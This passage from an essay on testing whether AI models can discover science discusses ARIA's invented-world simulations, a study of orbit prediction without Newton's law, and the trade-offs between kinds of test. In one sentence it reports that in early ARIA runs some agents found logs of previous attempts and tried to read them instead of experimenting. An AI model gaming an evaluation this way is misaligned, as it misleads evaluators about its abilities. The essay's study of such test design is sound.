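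An invented world can supply new questions without using up anyone's research. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes an experiment in which the British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency) built five such worlds, covering physics, chemistry, ecology, genetics, and cause and effect. Each world is a simulation with about five hidden rules that differ from Earth's, and three to six fictitious instruments for acting on the world or measuring it.

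The same model explores the world, proposes competing hypotheses, chooses one to test, runs the experiment and starts again with the result. It can continue for up to 24 hours before submitting its theory. Gemini and GPT models then count how many of the hidden rules the theory contains, and people check many of their decisions.

GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, where Gemini 3.5 Flash found only two. In the cause-and-effect world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the physics, ecology or genetics worlds, and some of those rules were not found by any model. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months. These results are good evidence that models can do more than recall known science, because ordinary scientific knowledge could easily mislead them in these worlds.

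The scores are somewhat generous. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and kept the best run. If a model had a 40% chance of finding each of five rules, independently, it would find two on average in a single run, but the best of three runs would average 2.9. Wrong rules also carry no penalty. Rowstron and Chadha acknowledge that a model that finds three rules and makes up two gets the same score as one that finds three and stops. A penalty would be easy to add in an invented world, because the designer knows which rules are false.

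Leakage also remained a problem. In early runs, some agents found logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing their own experiments. ARIA now isolates the runs and keeps the rules secret so they can't enter future training data. Rowstron and Chadha also worry that if AI models help to design the worlds, the rules may be easy for AI models to guess.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

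In 2025, Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues used a simpler invented world to test whether a model that predicts well has found the law behind its data. As The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* recounts, they trained a model with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems governed by Newton's law of gravity. The model predicted the planets' paths almost perfectly.

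The researchers then had the model predict the force on each planet and looked for a formula to fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The formula they found was nothing like this, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The model seemed to have learned many local rules for continuing an orbit rather than a single law.

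The model had little reason to learn a law of gravity. Assuming that a planet will move as far in the next minute as it did in the last gives nearly correct predictions without any knowledge of forces. Kepler, too, could predict where a planet would be without Newton's law. A tester who scores only predictions may therefore pass a system that has no theory. It is better to ask the system for the law itself and then try that law on a case unlike the training data, such as two stars of equal mass orbiting each other.

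The model was also tiny, and it was not trained to give explanations. The researchers found a similar failure in three much larger models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the orbital data in their prompts. These models predicted the paths well but gave forces that implied strange laws, even though their training text must have contained Newton's law many times. So a leaked answer helps only if the model recognizes where it applies. But these are 2025 models, and ARIA's results suggest that newer ones are better at finding rules when they can do experiments.

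### The designer decides what there is to find

In both experiments, somebody had already done much of the difficult work of forming a new theory. ARIA's instruments measured relevant quantities, and the model started with the information that the world had hidden rules and that the instruments were sufficient to find them. BACON had the same advantage when its makers gave it the two columns that contained Kepler's law.

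The designer also can't hide a law they can't imagine. A physicist of 1900 could have built a world with an inverse-cube law of gravity, but not one in which gravity was the curvature of spacetime. A designer today could build a world with curved spacetime, but a modern model would recognize it because its training data covers general relativity. Worlds with stranger laws avoid this problem, but it is unclear whether success in them is evidence that a model could make discoveries in physics, where new theories usually have to preserve most of what the old ones got right.

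The three kinds of test therefore have quite different weaknesses:

| | Historical discoveries | Unsolved problems | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Very likely in modern models, and hard to exclude in history-limited ones | Unlikely for famous problems, likelier for obscure ones | Low if designers keep the rules secret and the runs separate |
| Realism | Real science, but the tester selects the question and the evidence | Real research on questions that people have posed | The designer supplies the laws and the instruments |
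| Speed | Hours or days once a suitable model exists | Hours or days for a proof, often years for a theory about nature | Up to a day per run at ARIA |
| Sample size | Few great discoveries, thousands of smaller recent ones | Thousands in mathematics, but each works only once | As many as designers can build, though ARIA has built five |

Speed explains why most of the evidence from unsolved problems comes from mathematics. In other fields, a prospective test usually has to wait for other people's research. For example, nobody can score Mao's frozen questions about astronomy before 2031.

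An invented world could come closer to the physics of 1911 if it had a scientific literature. The designer would write papers by imaginary physicists who share a successful but false theory, disagree about a few measurements and have made some mistakes. The system would receive the papers and the instruments without being told that anything was wrong. In some worlds, the accepted theory would be correct, so a system that always proposes a new theory would lose marks. Building these worlds would take a lot of work, and having a language model write the papers could leak hindsight into them. The model would have to know the hidden law to make the experimental results consistent with it, and might give too much attention to the facts that turn out to matter.
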